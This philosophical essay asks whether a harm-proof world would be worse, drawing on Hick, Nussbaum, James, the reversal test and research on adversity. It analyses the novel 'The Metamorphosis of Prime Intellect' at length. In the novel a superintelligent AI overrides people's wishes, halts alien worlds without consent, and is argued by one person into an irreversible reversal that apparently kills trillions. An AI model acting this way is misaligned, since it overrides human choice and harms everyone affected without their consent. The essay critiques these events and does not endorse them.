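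Danger does not seem to be good in itself. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into some houses from the ground, raises the risk of lung cancer. A family who live above it for thirty years without falling ill have lived more dangerously than a family in a house without it, but nobody would say their lives went better for it. If people have to know about a danger and choose it for their lives to be better, then the good thing is facing danger, and the danger matters only because nobody can face it when it isn't there. Even Friedrich Nietzsche, in *The Gay Science* (1882), told his readers to live dangerously and build their cities on the slopes of Vesuvius because this was how to get the most fruitfulness and enjoyment out of life.

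### Hick's painless world

The English philosopher John Hick wanted to explain why a loving God would allow so much suffering. Critics of religion, he thought, assumed that a good creator would make the world as comfortable as possible, like a man building a cage for a pet. Hick believed the world was for "soul-making", in which free but immature people become better by dealing with real difficulties. To show that comfort would defeat this purpose, Hick (1963), in *The Problem of Evil*, imagined a world without pain or suffering. He developed the idea in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), which appeared in Portuguese as *O mal e o Deus do amor* (2018). His argument has six premises:

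1. In such a world, nobody could hurt anybody else. A murderer's knife would turn to paper, and a robbed bank would fill up with money again.
2. Nobody could get hurt by accident either. A climber who fell would float to the ground.
3. The laws of nature would therefore have to bend all the time. Gravity would operate at some moments and not at others, so there could be no science, and nobody would need to work.
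4. A wrong act is basically one that harms somebody. If nobody can come to harm, no act is wrong, and none is right by contrast.
5. Courage has no point where there is no danger, and kindness has none where nobody is in need, so people would never develop either.
6. The world exists so that people can develop such qualities.

Hick concludes that a harm-proof world, however pleasant, would be the worst possible one for soul-making. A reader who doesn't think the world has a purpose can replace the last premise with the claim that courage, kindness and love are among the best things in any life.

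Hick's premise that nature would have to behave irregularly does not fit every harm-proof world. He imagines harm being prevented before it occurs, as in Lem's ethicsphere. Prime Intellect mostly lets people fall and mends their legs afterwards, so gravity can stay constant and curious people can study it, though Hick would still be right that nobody has to.

The claim that only harmful acts are wrong seems too narrow. A man who secretly reads his sister's diary has wronged her, even if she never finds out and nothing comes of it. The Luzanian whose sleeve goes stiff as he swings at his neighbour has still tried to hit him. Hick could answer that after a few generations nobody would expect a punch to land, so nobody would bother to throw one, but people could still secretly read each other's diaries.

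Whether courage and kindness would lose their point depends on how much the imagined world leaves out. In the 1966 book, Hick first removes pain, and argues that people would then have little reason to farm, build or cooperate. He describes the loss of honesty, compassion and married love at the next step, when he removes all suffering. By suffering he means desperately wanting one's situation to be different, as people do when they feel remorse, shame or rejection. He thinks most human misery is of this sort. An ill person may suffer less from the pain than from worrying about her family or depending on others. Soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War could even welcome a wound, because it meant going home.

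A harm-proof world would leave most of this misery in place, so a kind person would still have plenty to do. A man whose wife has left him needs a friend to sit up with him, even though he can't starve or die. Hick's argument applies much better to the humanoids' world, where the operation on Sledge removes any distress his friends could have comforted.

### Gods who cannot be brave

In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum contrasts Plato, who thought the best things in life were invulnerable, with Aristotle, who did not. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her view that "each salient Aristotelian virtue seems inseparable from a risk of harm". She also finds a beauty in loving someone even though the love may not last, a beauty that a completely trustworthy love would lack.

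In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), Nussbaum argues that the gods of Greek myth can have at most a pale version of courage, because courage, as she understands it, is a way of acting in the face of death, and the gods can't die. Urquhart, in *Human Order*, similarly asks what sense it makes to call a god courageous. He suggests that the gods take such an interest in mortals because they find something beautiful in them that the gods lack.

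Courage seems to require something to fear, and pain is enough, so even the immortals of Greek myth can be brave or cowardly. When the Greek warrior Diomedes spears Ares in the *Iliad*, the god of war bellows with pain and runs home to complain to his father, though he could have stood his ground. Prometheus spends years chained to a rock, where an eagle eats his liver, because he gave fire to human beings and won't submit to Zeus. Few mortals have been braver. Immortals can still show a good deal of courage, but they can't show that of a soldier who gives up his life by throwing himself on a grenade, and that is a real loss.

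Generosity also requires sacrifice, though not necessarily danger. *And All Shall Be Changed*, a paper on virtue in the afterlife, recalls the poor widow in Luke's Gospel, who was more generous than the rich because she gave out of her poverty. Nobody in Cyberspace could make such a sacrifice by giving away food, but a music lover on Masaq' makes one when she gives a friend her only ticket to the new symphony.

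Nussbaum also thinks that good people run into more misfortune than bad ones. As First Things' *Friendship and Tragedy* explains, courage, political commitment and love of friends put people in situations where they can lose a great deal. The danger is often only a side effect of these good things. A dissident who campaigns for free elections may go to prison, but her goal is the elections. If a machine could keep her out of prison without interfering in the campaign, she would lose nothing she was working for.

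### Courage as a remedy

Even if courage requires danger, that doesn't mean anyone should want danger. A town needs a fire brigade because it has fires, and its residents would prefer to have neither. Occasionally a firefighter is caught lighting fires so that he can put them out. The town is right to prosecute him, even though he may have been brave each time he went in.

Hick comes close to agreeing. He says suffering has no value of its own and contributes to God's plan only through what people do to overcome it. He even says it ought to be abolished. If so, a machine that abolished suffering would complete the work that brave and generous people had begun, and it would be strange for those people to wish the machine had failed.

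One reply is that courage has value even when it achieves nothing. People admire the courage of a man who drowns trying to reach a child he could never have saved. They seem to think it good in itself that he cared so much.

In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), Hurka argues that compassion for someone in pain is good in itself, but always less good than the pain is bad. The same would be true of courage and the danger it responds to. This explains why people can admire a rescuer without being glad that anyone needed rescuing.

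His principle works less well when many people respond to one misfortune. In 1987 a toddler, Jessica McClure, fell down a well in Texas, and millions of people followed the long rescue on television. Each viewer's sympathy may have been worth less than her ordeal, but their combined sympathy might have been worth more, which would make her fall a good thing. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, so there must be some limit on adding up sympathy in this way. But anyone who defends danger for the sake of the virtues has to add up the good responses and weigh them against the suffering.

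People may also be brave without ever proving it. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a woman may be someone who would run into a burning house even if no house near her ever burns. Hick would answer that people, unlike the glass, get this trait through practice. That is probably true of most people, and it gives parents a reason to let children climb trees, but children can practise on trees with soft ground underneath.

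### Who suffers and who grows

Hick writes that calamity sometimes produces patience and strength, and sometimes resentment, fear and selfishness. In the 1966 book he goes further, saying that soul-making appears to fail in this world at least as often as it succeeds. He describes a child who dies of meningitis and leaves her parents with only an empty ache, and admits that he can see no gain in it for anybody's soul.

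Hick does think there is a reason why suffering strikes people so haphazardly. If everyone who suffered either deserved it or was certain to benefit, nobody would feel much compassion, just as nobody rushes to rescue a patient from painful treatment that will cure her. People help one another because suffering looks undeserved and pointless. This is awkward for his theory, because a nurse who became convinced that her patients' pain was improving them would have less reason to give them morphine. Soul-making therefore works best if caregivers don't believe in it. Hick accepts that suffering has to remain a mystery, and argues that the mystery helps make people kind.

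In the part of the book reprinted as *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* (1966), he argues that the final justification for the suffering comes after death, when everyone will eventually share in an endless good that makes any finite suffering worthwhile. He says that if any life were wasted for ever, God would be either less than perfectly loving or less than all-powerful.

A defender of danger who doesn't believe in an afterlife can't use this answer. The child with meningitis stays dead, and although her parents or doctors may become wiser, she gains nothing and was never asked. *God and the Problem of Evil* argues that even someone who accepts Hick's view of the soul can make sense of only some evil, and cannot justify the kinds and amounts that exist.

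A harm-proof machine could provide some of what Hick needed heaven to provide. In Cyberspace nobody dies young, and a person who goes through something dreadful can then have centuries to make use of the experience. If hardship does improve people, the best place for it would be a world where everyone survives it.

### A week at Chautauqua

A safe and pleasant place can feel wrong to someone who is only visiting, and arguments about virtue don't explain why. The American philosopher and psychologist William James had this experience at Chautauqua, a lakeside summer community in New York State, and described it in *What Makes a Life Significant?*, a lecture published in 1899. He went for a day out of curiosity and stayed for a week. He called it "a serious and studious picnic on a gigantic scale", and admired its lectures, music, sport and college, as well as the absence of poverty, drunkenness,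 crime and police.

James was surprised to feel relieved when he left Chautauqua. He caught himself longing for something savage, even something as bad as an Armenian massacre, to set the balance straight. Massacres in the Ottoman Empire had killed many tens of thousands of Armenians only a few years before, and James meant the remark to shock. He decided that Chautauqua lacked "precipitousness", by which he meant intensity, strenuous effort and danger, and that good had won there so completely that no trace of the battle remained.

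James writes here as a spectator, saying that people want to watch the struggle and lose interest once the winners sit down to enjoy the results. This reasonably explains why Chautauqua would make a dull novel, but it is a poor reason to wish danger on the people who live there. James was also only a visitor, and most of the people around him were on holiday from lives that already contained plenty of struggle. A quiet week may be just what such people need.

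On the train to Buffalo, William James saw a workman high up on the iron frame of a new building and decided that he had been looking for heroism in battles and adventures when labourers were showing it every day. But James saw the man only through a window, and the man might have preferred to work with a harness. When engineers hung a safety net under the Golden Gate Bridge in the 1930s, it caught nineteen falling men, who formed a club to celebrate. Even with the net, the men on the bridge still had to work at a terrifying height in the wind.

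By the end of the lecture, danger is a much smaller part of James's answer. He thinks a significant life combines an ideal with the courage and endurance to pursue it. Toil and courage alone are not enough, because a labourer may endure his work only for the wages. Ideals alone are not enough either, because anyone can hold them without acting on them. In "The Moral Equivalent of War" (1910), he proposed drafting young men to work in mines, on fishing boats and on building sites, where they would acquire a soldier's toughness without killing anyone. He wanted this work for its hardness, though some of it was also dangerous.

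### How much danger would be right?

If a world with no danger would be too tame, someone has to say how much danger there should be. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest a way to examine such questions. They consider people who think that safely raising human intelligence would have bad results, and ask them whether lowering it would be better. Most will say no. They are then claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.

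Such a claim may be true, but it needs a reason. A quantity that varies smoothly can take many values, and usually only a few of them are local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if history had left us at one. People who can't explain why we would be at one may be showing status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of California electricity customers that shows how strong this bias can be. Some customers had a reliable supply and others a much less reliable one, and both groups could choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper service that the other group had. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one. People used to a dangerous world might likewise prefer to keep its dangers.

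Anyone who thinks less danger would make life worse should say whether more would make it better. Road accidents killed 7,985 people in Great Britain in 1966 and 1,624 in 2023, although there is now far more traffic. If danger on this scale builds character, the country has lost a great deal of character since the 1960s, and that would be a reason to remove seat belts from cars. Nobody proposes this, and nobody seems to have thought in 1966 that the number of deaths was about right.

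Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways in which someone might justify the present level of a quantity. Each can be tried on danger:

| Possible reason | Applied to danger |
|---|---|
| Evolution has adapted us to this level | Our ancestors lived with far more danger than most people in rich countries do now, so this would support an increase |
| Changing would be costly | People like Caroline might never adjust, but their great-grandchildren would not have to |
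| The results are uncertain | People who forget how to look after themselves would be helpless if the machine failed |
| Change might turn us into different people | Growing up does that too, and few people regret it |

The uncertainty is the best of these reasons, but it is a strange one for someone defending danger to give, because it implies that the safe world might not be safe enough.

Bostrom and Ord add the Double Reversal Test, a story that accounts for the disruption change can cause. A version about danger might go like this. A new kind of storm begins to kill thousands of people a year, and engineers build a warning system that saves as many lives, so the overall risk stays the same. Decades later the storms stop, but the system still warns of floods and fires, so life is safer than it was before the storms began. Anyone who thought the original amount of danger was right would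 have to favour switching the system off. Hardly anyone would, which suggests that few people value the present amount of danger for its own sake.

The best answer to the test is that having no danger is different in kind from having a little. On this view, courage needs some danger, but ten times as much danger would not make courage ten times as valuable. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, and ending all harm would be about as large a change as anyone could make. Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies to fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked a way to meet its challenge.

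But this answer doesn't justify the world as it is. If a little danger is enough, the best world would have only a little, and today's has far too much. Hick objects that if God had removed Hitler, we would complain about Mussolini, and if there had been no Second World War, we would ask why there had to be a First. Each time the worst evil goes, he argues, the next one becomes the worst, so there is nowhere to stop short of paradise. Hick is probably right that people would keep complaining, but the world still improved when smallpox disappeared in the 1970s, even though another disease then became the one people most wanted to be rid of.

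The answer also leaves open who should bear the remaining danger. At present it falls mostly on people who are poor or unlucky, few of whom chose it. The Culture's arrangement seems much fairer, since lava rafters who want to risk death can do so while their neighbours stay at home with a backup.

### Does adversity make people stronger?

Psychologists have studied whether some hardship is better for people than none. In the best-known study, *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010), Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Silver followed a national sample of 2,398 Americans for several years. They asked people which misfortunes they had been through, such as serious illness, violence or bereavement, and measured their distress and satisfaction with life. People who had been through a moderate amount of adversity were better off than both those who had been through a great deal and those who reported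 none. People who reported none also coped less well than the moderate group when something bad did happen.

This is the kind of reason the reversal test requires, because it describes a best amount somewhere in the middle. But the researchers could not assign misfortunes at random. Somebody who reaches middle age without losing anyone may have had few people to lose, and loneliness would make her unhappy whatever else happened. Others may have forgotten or concealed their troubles. Seery and his colleagues later found a similar pattern when people put their hands in painfully cold water, so the difference is not only in how people describe their lives, although that experiment could not control the volunteers' pasts either.

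The result may also have little bearing on a harm-proof world. Moderate adversity seems to help partly by preparing people for more of it, much as a vaccine does. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination once the disease was gone, because the vaccine still caused sore arms and rare serious reactions but no longer had a benefit. If hardship is useful as preparation, it likewise loses much of its use when there is nothing left to prepare for, though in Cyberspace it might still prepare people for heartbreak.

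Many people say that a terrible experience changed them for the better, bringing closer relationships, greater strength or a new appreciation of life. Psychologists call this post-traumatic growth. These reports are sincere, but they rely on people remembering accurately what they used to be like. Patricia Frazier and colleagues (2009) tested students twice, about two months apart, and 122 of them went through something traumatic in between. The growth these students reported was largely unrelated to the change in their scores. Those who reported more growth tended to have become more distressed, while those whose scores had improved tended to have become less distressed.

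Two months is a short time to grow wiser, and the students' traumas were probably milder than a war or a cancer diagnosis. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (2019), a larger review by Judith Mangelsdorf, Michael Eid and Maike Luhmann, draws on longer studies. It combines 122 studies that followed people over time, with more than 98,000 participants in total. Self-esteem, relationships and sense of mastery tended to improve after bad events, but also after good ones, such as the birth of a child, and the reviewers found no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect. They found no real growth in meaning or spirituality after either. Most of the studies with a comparison group showed no significant difference between people who had been through the event and people who had not, so some of the improvement may just come with time.

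All this suggests that people can often grow without suffering, though it doesn't show that suffering never improves anyone. It also suggests that survivors' accounts, however sincere, are weak evidence of how much they have changed. Survivors have good reason to look for something worthwhile in what happened to them, and finding it may help them carry on, whether or not their friends would notice a change in them.

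### Danger for fun

Some people seek danger by choice. The American sociologist Stephen Lyng spent several years among skydivers, flying the planes they jumped from, and in 1990 he published an account of what he called edgework. Edgeworkers go as close as they can to the line between control and disaster. The skydivers said they felt more real and more alive during a jump than in ordinary life.

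Lyng found that edgeworkers usually had little interest in gambling, because they disliked risks they could not influence. They valued danger less for itself than for the chance to keep control when most people would panic, and they tended to think that those who died had lacked that ability. Their view is the motorcyclist's second belief, that danger makes possible a kind of nerve she values. The Death Jockeys are not doing edgework in Lyng's sense, because they know beforehand that the exhibition will kill them.

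Other people enjoy being frightened only when they are safe. Paul Rozin and colleagues (2013), in *Glad to Be Sad*, asked students and people recruited online about 29 experiences that are unpleasant at first, including burning hot chilli, sad films, frightening rides and painful massages. A substantial number of people enjoyed each of them. Rozin calls this benign masochism. People enjoy the contrast between their body's alarm and their knowledge that nothing is wrong. Someone who enjoys the burn of a chilli sauce would spit it out if she learned that it was really injuring her tongue.

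Safety is part of the enjoyment of pleasures like these, and a harm-proof world would be an excellent place to pursue them. But the study relied on what people said they liked and did not test what happened when the safety was taken away. A field study published in 2020 measured fear more directly. Marc Malmdorf Andersen and colleagues fitted 110 visitors to a Danish haunted house with heart monitors and found that they enjoyed a moderate amount of fear more than too little, which was dull, or too much, which was unpleasant. The visitors were afraid only of actors in masks, so people can feel the most enjoyable amount of fear without being in danger.

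Skydivers have worked hard to remove real danger from their sport, and they keep jumping now that it is safer. Most carry a device that opens the reserve parachute if they are still falling fast near the ground. Bill Booth, who designed much of the modern equipment, joked that skydivers would take more chances as the gear became safer, so the death rate would stay the same. Experienced jumpers did take to small, fast parachutes, and some began to die while landing under parachutes that had opened properly. But the death rate still fell. American skydivers made about 3.65 million jumps in 2023, and ten of them died. Far more died in a typical year of the 1970s, when people jumped much less.

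## The case for ending a harm-proof world

Caroline can't give up Cyberspace the way a bored skydiver can give up skydiving, because Prime Intellect won't let her die and there is nowhere else to go. In chapter seven of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, she realises she might be able to talk the machine into undoing the Change, and she tries at once, without consulting the fourteen trillion other people who live there.

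Lawrence gives Caroline the idea by showing her Prime Intellect's Action Potential for reversing the Change. This is the harm of reversing it divided by the harm of leaving things as they are, and the machine has to act if the figure drops below one. The figure has fallen for centuries and now stands at 4.6. Prime Intellect can hear Caroline but won't answer, so she talks to it and watches the figure on Lawrence's old television.

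### Five minutes of argument

Caroline's case, as Williams presents it, has six steps:

1. To be human, a person must have something "to fight, to resist, to work for".
2. The Change gave people everything, so they have nothing left to work for and are no longer human, though some might become human again if the machine reversed it.
3. People who find the pleasure centres of their own brains never come out again, and are dead to the world.
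4. Prime Intellect has to help anyone who asks for this, and given endless time everyone will ask.
5. In the long run, everybody in Cyberspace will therefore be dead or no longer human.
6. The Change will therefore cause far more death than it prevented.

The figure falls each time she makes a point. If the machine's estimate of the harm of reversal stays the same, the harm it attributes to the Change must have grown. The last column below shows that growth, starting from 1.

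| What happens | Action Potential | Counted harm of the Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before Caroline speaks | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| She says that she has not been human since the Change | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| She says it is probably too late for people like AnneMarie | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| She says more people will follow AnneMarie, and the machine will have to help them | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| She says that eventually everybody will | 1.4 | 3.3 |
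| She concludes that the Change will cause more death than it prevented | About 1.12 | 4.1 |
| Lawrence says that he agrees | 1.002 | 4.59 |
| Lawrence orders the stimulation of his own pleasure centre | 0.999 | 4.60 |

For the figure to fall below one, the counted harm of the Change has to grow more than 4.6-fold. Caroline produces most of that increase with facts Prime Intellect already had, by persuading it to look further ahead and to count more people as dead. Her argument may also have reduced the counted harm of reversal, because if the inhabitants are no longer human, destroying them harms fewer humans.

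Lawrence objects that the machine lacks the resources to undo the Change. He expects the attempt to crash its top copy, and thinks everything will most likely lock up and nothing will ever happen again. Caroline replies that it will do something, and might at least restart the alien worlds. But the figure on the screen compares only a successful reversal with the present, leaving out the chance of a crash that ends everyone's lives. Even a machine that accepted every step of her argument would therefore have had good reason to leave the Change in place.

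Lawrence's agreement takes the figure from 1.12 to 1.002, although he gives no reasons. He then tells Prime Intellect to stimulate his pleasure centre one neuron at a time and remember the ones he likes. He gives this order to push the figure down, not because he is tempted, so it does not prove that even he would succumb in the end.

The figure reaches 0.999. The house disappears, the sky begins to boil, and both of them lose consciousness.

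### Whether everybody would succumb

Caroline's prediction that everybody will enter pleasure stimulation accounts for nearly half of the increase in counted harm. Her only reason is that pleasure stimulation is a black hole, which people can fall into but never leave. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state. If a person's yearly chance of entering one never drops below some fixed figure above zero, however small, that person is certain to enter it eventually.

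The novel gives no figure, so suppose that each inhabitant has a 0.1% chance of entering pleasure stimulation in her first year in Cyberspace. That yearly chance might stay the same forever, or it might fall gradually, halving every century, as people get better at resisting with practice.

| Time in Cyberspace | Still free, if the chance stays the same | Still free, if it halves every century |
|---|---|---|
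| 100 years | 90% | 93% |
| 600 years | 55% | 87% |
| 6,000 years | 0.25% | 87% |
| For ever | 0% | 87% |

If the chance of succumbing stays constant, Caroline is right, though 35 billion of the original fourteen trillion people would still be free after 6,000 years, and the last of them would probably hold out for about 30,000. If the chance instead halves every century, about 87% never succumb, because their total risk stays small even over endless time. Endless time alone therefore doesn't prove her claim.

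Some people can hold out forever only if their chance of succumbing shrinks quickly with age. If it is 0.1% a year at age 100 and halves each time a person's age doubles, everyone still succumbs eventually, though half of them last about 100,000 years. Caroline would need to know how temptation changes over a very long life, and she has less than six centuries of evidence. Lawrence tells her that many people besides AnneMarie have gone in, but Caroline has never gone in herself, despite hating Cyberspace for nearly six hundred years. The chance could also rise with age if people run out of other things to enjoy.

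Even if everyone eventually succumbs, Cyberspace won't necessarily empty. In his essay on the Singularity, Williams puts the Change in about 1988, when Earth had roughly five billion people. To reach fourteen trillion in 590 years, the population must have grown by about 1.3% a year, thirteen times the rate of loss supposed above. The population can't grow forever if the machine has limited resources, but a much lower birth rate would still replace the people who drop out.

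The comparison with deaths in the old world is harder to defend. Death was an absorbing state too, and people reached it much sooner. With a constant 0.1% chance each year, a person spends 1,000 years in Cyberspace on average before she succumbs to pleasure stimulation. If she would otherwise have died at seventy-five, the Change has postponed her end by centuries without adding another one, even if pleasure stimulation is exactly as bad as death. By the comparative definition of harm, she is far better off.

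Caroline could answer that the total is still larger, because Cyberspace has so many more people. But nearly all of them were born there. If Prime Intellect had never made the Change, Timothy would not have existed, so he could not have died a more natural death in a better world.

### Human, alive and dead

Caroline's definition of a human being does not fit Caroline herself. She has spent six centuries resisting Prime Intellect, and she has just rowed across a planet to complain about it. The definition also excludes people in the old world whom anyone would call human. A newborn has nothing to work for, and in her last years in the nursing home Caroline could do little but wait.

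She may really be describing a good human life. That would be a much more reasonable claim, but it would be about wellbeing rather than death. A man who has drifted for thirty years may have wasted them, but he is still alive.

Prime Intellect is open to Caroline's argument because it recognises people partly by their desires. Lawrence explains that the Three Laws work like instincts in the machine, and that it noticed needs such as hunger and breathing drive humans in much the same way. A person under pleasure stimulation no longer asks for anything, so the machine is unsure whether she counts as human. Caroline turns that doubt into a claim that nobody does, including herself. If the machine had fully accepted that she wasn't human, it would not have had to obey or protect her, and could have ignored the rest of her speech.

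In his essay, Williams sides with her about AnneMarie. He writes that the novel implicitly treats people in pleasure stimulation as no longer "existing", "even if they are taking up RAM and CPU cycles". They resemble the dead in that they have no plans, their friends can't reach them, and they will never speak again. Someone who loved AnneMarie might reasonably grieve for her.

But suppose Prime Intellect mistakenly began stimulating her pain centres instead. Anyone who found out would want it to stop at once, and would be horrified to learn that it had been going on for a century. Nobody would say her pain didn't matter because she was dead. If pain would still be bad for her, then things can still go well or badly for her, and a hedonist would add that they are in fact going extremely well.

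People may also be able to leave the stimulation. Nobody asks to, but Prime Intellect could stop it at any moment if ordered to. Death Jockeys already give the machine orders that override anything they say later, and they added time limits after AnneMarie's case. A person could book a week of pleasure stimulation in the same way. She might book another as soon as she came out, but between bookings she would have a clear head and her friends would have a chance to talk to her.

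### An empty Earth

In Williams's eighth chapter, Caroline wakes in a grassy pit that was once the basement of her hospital, with a young body and no tattoos. She finds Lawrence staring at the shadows under a tree. He has noticed a band of light where the sun's rays bend around the edge of a leaf, a detail that Prime Intellect leaves out of its simulated light unless someone asks for it. He concludes that they are on the physical Earth and can die there.

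Lawrence and Caroline are the only people left, and almost everything that people ever made is gone. Lawrence sobs that he killed everyone. Caroline tells him that their whole culture built Prime Intellect, and that somebody else would eventually have made something similar. This may partly excuse him for building the machine, but it doesn't excuse either of them for breaking it, because nobody else was about to break it.

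Caroline is very good at surviving, after centuries of being dropped into hostile places for sport. She lights a fire by twirling a stick, kills rabbits with thrown stones and sews with a bone needle. Within about a week, Lawrence is more content than he had thought possible, and he falls in love with her.

She is happy too, but already worried. She tells him that they could stay where they are and live "long, comfortable, boring lives", and proposes walking from California to Arkansas, where she grew up. He protests that they might die on the way, and she agrees. She now has mortality, danger and plenty of work, but still thinks she needs an unnecessary journey to keep from getting bored, so the harm-proof world evidently caused only some of her boredom.

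Caroline and Lawrence cross the Rocky Mountains. Their first child, Nugget, is born at the mouth of an old mine, and a son called Ozark follows on the way to Arkansas. They settle on a ridge near the hot springs that a vanished town was named after, and over the years the family becomes a village. When Lawrence dies, 42 years after the fall of Prime Intellect, the villagers have built only four funeral pyres before his. One of Ozark's sons fell from a cliff, two people died in hunting accidents, and one died in childbirth. Caroline spent hundreds of years dying for sport, but that has not prepared her for losing someone. She weeps beside the fire, which shocks her family because they have never seen her cry.

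The villagers don't build pyres for stillborn babies, or for the sick ones they leave outdoors because there is no hope for them. Caroline has taught them that these children were never human. This belief makes the custom easier to bear and, like her argument to Prime Intellect, it works by no longer treating some of the victims as victims.

### What the village doesn't know

Caroline hides nearly everything about the past. She buries the arrowheads she finds so that no one will think of the bow, and she smashes the stone signs at old Civil War forts so that her children can't read them. Lawrence teaches the children to write anyway, the one point on which he won't give in.

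From the age of eight, Nugget writes down words she overhears her parents use, on pieces of birch bark that she keeps in hollow trees. Some sound shameful, such as "TEEVEE". She wonders what sort of tree a "TRIGONOMEE TREE" is and what it might be good for. In the seventy-third year, Caroline, who is dying, reveals that she has known about the bark for more than fifty years. She offers Nugget a story about the world before in return for help getting down to the hot spring for a bath. After telling it, she offers the computer's name as well, if Nugget will have the writing burned with her. She then asks Nugget never to repeat the name or the other words.

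Caroline expects some of her descendants to die because she has kept bows secret, since hunters without them have to get close enough to an animal for it to attack. She accepts this because someone who learned to shoot arrows at deer would one day shoot one at his brother. This is a serious argument, though people can also murder without bows. Her secrecy also puts her in a role that she hated in Prime Intellect. She has decided what is good for everybody, withheld the means of choosing otherwise, and kept her reasons to herself. Lawrence never approved of the plan, and near the end she is unsure of it too.

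Caroline tells Nugget that nothing mattered in Cyberspace because anyone could undo anything with a wish. She values the tattoos on her old skin because she will die with them. But as she lies in the hot spring, she thinks that she would become young again and go back to help her people if she could. Prime Intellect used to make her young again whenever she asked.

### The people who disappeared

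If the ending is what it appears to be, fourteen trillion people died when Caroline got the life she wanted. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, so she and Lawrence ended about 120 times as many lives as there have been in real history. Most of the dead did not share her dislike of the machine. The village would have to grow into a large civilisation and last tens of thousands of years before fourteen trillion people had lived in it.

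In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Williams describes a sequel that was about a third finished when he wrote the note. It assumes that everybody wakes up in Cyberspace after chapter eight, though he warns that it won't be quite that simple, and it follows two new characters who succeed where Caroline and Lawrence failed. If nobody died after all, Caroline caused much less harm than she risked, but only by luck, because she didn't know people would survive when she pushed the number down.

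The alien worlds are a better reason for what she did than anything she told the machine about pleasure. In the first chapter, Prime Intellect told her that 14,623 planets had life by a very loose definition, and that 429 of them had creatures complex enough that they might have learned to use technology. Nobody asked for these creatures' consent either, and unlike humans, they got no centuries of comfort in return.

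Lawrence says that humans now outnumber the aliens, though they did not at the time of the Change. Ending Cyberspace to bring back the aliens would therefore lose more lives than it restored. Numbers may not settle the matter, since the aliens were there first and a larger population doesn't give humans a right to what was taken from the aliens. But the inhabitants of Cyberspace didn't stop the aliens' worlds, and most of them probably never knew it had happened. Ending Cyberspace would kill these people, which is harder to justify than making them give back what was taken.

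Caroline also had no good reason to think the aliens would benefit. Lawrence told her he wasn't sure the machine could restart them, and Williams never reveals whether it did. Stars shine over the empty Earth, but nobody in the village will be able to visit them for a very long time.

Caroline could have spent her five minutes making the opposite argument, that the aliens already counted as people. They account for much of Prime Intellect's doubt about the Change. If it recognises people by their needs, a creature on another planet that gets hungry, looks for food and then wants something else has a fair claim to be one. If it had agreed, Prime Intellect would have had to treat leaving the aliens stopped as a harm, and it can clearly run creatures from storage, because that is where it got the rabid dog for her exhibition. It might still have thought the aliens too dangerous, and Lawrence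 had been trying to persuade it for centuries, but nobody would have died if she had failed.

### Remedies that leave the world running

Someone who finds an endless safe life unbearable could be free to end it. Prime Intellect would have to accept that a competent adult may refuse rescue for good, as Sledge could refuse the humanoids' help in "With Folded Hands". This would answer the complaint that Caroline can't choose to die, as Elina Makropulos does when she stops taking the elixir.

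A right to die would also let people make a choice they can't reverse. If a person had a 1% chance each year of a mood so bad that she would ask to die, she would have only about one chance in 400 of getting through 600 years without one. If Prime Intellect granted every request at once, passing moods would eventually kill nearly everyone. A waiting period would help a great deal. Prime Intellect could ask her again every year for ten years and act only if her answer never changed. This would stop someone who had just lost a lover from dying on impulse, while still allowing a person to die if she had thought about it for a decade and was sure.

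Caroline wants a different life more than she wants to die, so a dangerous region would suit her better. Prime Intellect could set aside a planet like the one in chapter eight, with real weather, ordinary ageing and permanent death. Adults who understood the terms could move there, and everyone else could stay at home. The Culture's lava rafters have a similar choice, although they can go home afterwards.

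Someone would have to decide who could leave such a planet. A settler who can call for rescue when she breaks a leg no longer faces the real danger she came for, but one who can't may die regretting a promise she made three centuries earlier. She could choose in advance to give up rescue for a term of years or for life, but her children would be born into the danger without having agreed to it.

Cyberspace already has a rule that might help, which let Timothy leave his parents' Catholic world by signing for independence at fourteen. A child on the dangerous planet could have the same right, as long as somebody told her she could live elsewhere. Some children would still die before they were old enough to choose, but Prime Intellect could rescue anyone under fourteen. Caroline would probably find this irritating, but she would have little reason to call it a great injustice.

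Williams proposes "managed un-growth", in which immortals would gradually forget or be periodically reset. This would do for them what decay and death do in ordinary life. He takes the reset from the film *Vanilla Sky*, and thinks occasional unpleasantness of this kind might be worth accepting in exchange for an almost unlimited amount of pleasantness.

Gradual forgetting would be easier to accept than a reset, because people already forget things over time. If a woman returns every century to the mind she had at thirty, she forgets everyone she has met since, and her husband of eighty years has to introduce himself to her. He would feel something like bereavement, even though she felt fine. Someone would also have to keep a record of what she had tried before, or she might repeat the same mistakes every century.

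Williams also considers having machines rewire people so they can be happy without ever changing. He doubts whether they would still be human, or even alive. Forgetting also changes a person, but she still wants things and pursues them. Under Lawrence's rules, the machine could make Caroline forget only with her permission, and she would refuse because she is determined to remember the old world. Yet she imposes something similar on everyone else in the village by keeping ten thousand years of civilisation from them.

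None of these remedies would restart the aliens, and forgetting would not give anyone real stakes. But the remedies do answer particular complaints, and they leave contented people as they were. In his note on the sequel, Williams says that one of his characters' biggest problems is that they have no purpose. He found purpose himself without the world ending. He says he put the book aside because he had found so much of it in teaching himself engineering and making test blocks in his garage from papercrete, a mixture of paper and cement.

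Caroline never asked Prime Intellect for a right to die or a planet with permanent death. A defender can say that it would have refused both, so she could only destroy its world or leave it as it was. That may be right, but she took only five minutes to change its mind about which people counted as alive. She could have argued in the same way that keeping an unwilling person alive for ever is a harm, and asked for an exception that affected only volunteers.

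### Asimov restores the danger

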